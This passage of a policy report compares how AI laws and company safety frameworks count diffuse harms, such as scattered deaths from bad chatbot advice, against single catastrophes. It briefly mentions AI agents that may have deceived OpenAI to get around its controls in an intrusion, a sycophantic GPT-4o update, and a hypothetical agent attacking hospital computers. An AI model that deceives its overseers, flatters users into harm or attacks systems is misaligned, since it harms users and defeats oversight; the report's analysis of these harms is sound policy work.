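Suppose a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day gives fatal advice about stopping a medicine once in every 350 million conversations. Two people die each week, or 104 a year, about twice the threshold of 50. The deaths happen in different homes on different days, so they are probably not a "single incident". Neither law defines that phrase, and a lawyer could argue that the deaths are one incident if one faulty update caused them all. Even then, neither law would count them, because the chatbot hasn't helped to make a weapon, escaped anyone's control or done anything that would be murder if a person did it. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 10 wouldn't change that.

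Financial harm can also fall outside what these laws and rules count. If a chatbot's honest mistakes cost 40 million people $30 each, the total loss is $1.2 billion, but it comes from millions of separate events, none of which is theft.

Harm that falls outside SB 53 and the RAISE Act is still subject to other laws, including the liability law under which families have sued OpenAI over GPT-4o. The two acts mainly require disclosure, so in practice a company doesn't have to tell the state about deaths that fall outside them. The Hugging Face intrusion, which killed and injured nobody, might have to be reported, but only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

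From 2027, California officials must review some of SB 53's definitions every year, including "frontier model" but not "catastrophic risk". New York's office can recommend changes to any part of its law.

### What companies promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company prepares for capabilities that could cause severe harm, which a footnote defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. At 104 deaths a year, the chatbot in the example would take about 19 years to cause 2,000 deaths.

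A risk must also be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible before OpenAI tracks it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A slow rise in emotional dependence would probably fail the last criterion. The novelty requirement is similar to the baseline in the harm formula, because it excludes damage that people could do just as easily without the new AI.

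OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o. It said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz called the reasoning "entirely unpersuasive" and quoted the old threshold for the highest risk level, which was content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest.

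Keeping the persuasion category probably wouldn't have stopped the GPT-4o update. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion in 2024, and the old framework allowed the release of models at that level. The framework measured how persuasive a model could be, whereas the April update caused harm by mildly persuading a great many people in the wrong direction.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still using the April 2025 version on 1 September, when it decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached the framework's critical level for cybersecurity.

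The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, similarly defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that wouldn't have happened without it. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but it is still about catastrophic risks. The company's research on conversations that might mislead people is part of its other safety work.

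After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised that behaviour problems could block a launch, and said it would act on such problems even when it could not measure them precisely. This promise is the closest either company has come to a release rule for diffuse harm. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests before release. But it has published no failure rate that would stop a launch, so outsiders can't tell when it has broken the promise.

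The GPT-6 Luna update of 29 October 2026 shows the difficulty. It was meant to reduce flattery, and OpenAI released it even though it had worse results on mental health and factual accuracy. On the same day, the company reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including minimising harm, and acknowledged that its current models don't fully reflect the new version (CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*).

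### Rules aimed at diffuse harm

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It sets no threshold for users or computing power. Operators must have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must by default remind that user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

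From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This will be one of the first official counts related to a diffuse AI harm, but it measures prevalence rather than how often systems fail. Operators with more sensitive detectors will report more referrals, and nobody will be able to turn the counts into rates unless operators also publish how many users they have.

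New York has a similar law on AI companions, in force since November 2025. The EU banned one source of diffuse harm, AI tools that make fake nude images of real people. The ban took effect in early December 2026 and applies to services of any size.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has the broadest legal basis for adding up small harms. It can act against an unfair practice that causes substantial injury if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits don't outweigh it. Under its 1980 policy statement, an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people". In 1988, a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's decision against the pest control company Orkin, which had raised fees that its contracts had fixed. More than 200,000 customers paid over $7 million extra in total, roughly $35 each.

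The same statement says that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, while risks to health and safety can. So the FTC could more easily act over dangerous medical advice than over loneliness. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. The orders were part of a study to gather information before any decision about enforcement.

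State attorneys general can use consumer protection laws that impose a penalty for each violation, so the total penalty grows as a product reaches more people. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so 10,000 violations could cost a company up to $25 million. In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies about sycophantic and delusional replies. They asked the companies to allow independent audits and to notify users who had received harmful replies, as businesses do after a data breach. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and eight states announced suits against OpenAI in October 2026.

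### Should the thresholds be wider?

The table shows how the main rules treat two disasters. The first is the 104 deaths from bad medical advice, spread over a year. In the second, an unreleased AI agent attacks hospital computers, and 60 patients die in one night.

| Rule | 104 deaths over a year | 60 deaths in one night |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Yes, if the service is large enough and the chat function counts | No, the agent has no public users |
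| EU AI Act | Yes, if the developer learns of the deaths | Probably |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | Yes, through its tests of cyber capability |
| SB 243 | Only if the advice involves suicide or self-harm | No |

Those who want wider thresholds can argue that scattered deaths can add up to more than a single disaster causes. Drug regulation shows that counting scattered deaths is possible. American drug makers must report serious and unexpected side effects to the government within 15 days, even when only one patient is affected and nobody has proved that the drug was responsible. Regulators then look through the reports for patterns that no single doctor could see.

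In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the stricter predecessor of SB 53. He warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only models above a computing threshold. The legislature said it set that limit to avoid burdening smaller companies.

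Opponents of wider thresholds argue, with good reason, that rules about catastrophes have to work in advance because nobody can undo the release of a bioweapon. If a chatbot gives bad advice, the company can change it within a day, and courts and regulators can penalise the company later. Opponents also argue that a single law covering both kinds of harm would distract safety teams from the worst risks. Their case is weaker for harms that go unnoticed for years, since nobody corrects or penalises them.

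They can also argue that existing rules would be enough if regulators enforced them. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation, given that the DSA should already have required X to assess Grok. Companies also face overlapping duties. According to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, OpenAI's obligations under the DSA don't fully match those under the AI Act.

The hardest problem is deciding what to count. A threshold of 50 deaths a year would require knowing which deaths a chatbot caused, and the courts hearing the GPT-4o cases haven't settled that for even one person. A threshold based on failures would be easier to apply, because companies can already estimate, for instance, how often their models reinforce delusions. But companies that look hardest for failures could be more likely to exceed it. Suppose two chatbots each fail 1,000 times a day, one company detects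 90% of its failures and the other 10%, and the law applies above 500 reported failures a day. Only the first company, which reports 900, would fall under the law. Regulators could avoid this by having outsiders grade a random sample of each company's conversations in the same way, though the outsiders would then be reading private chats.
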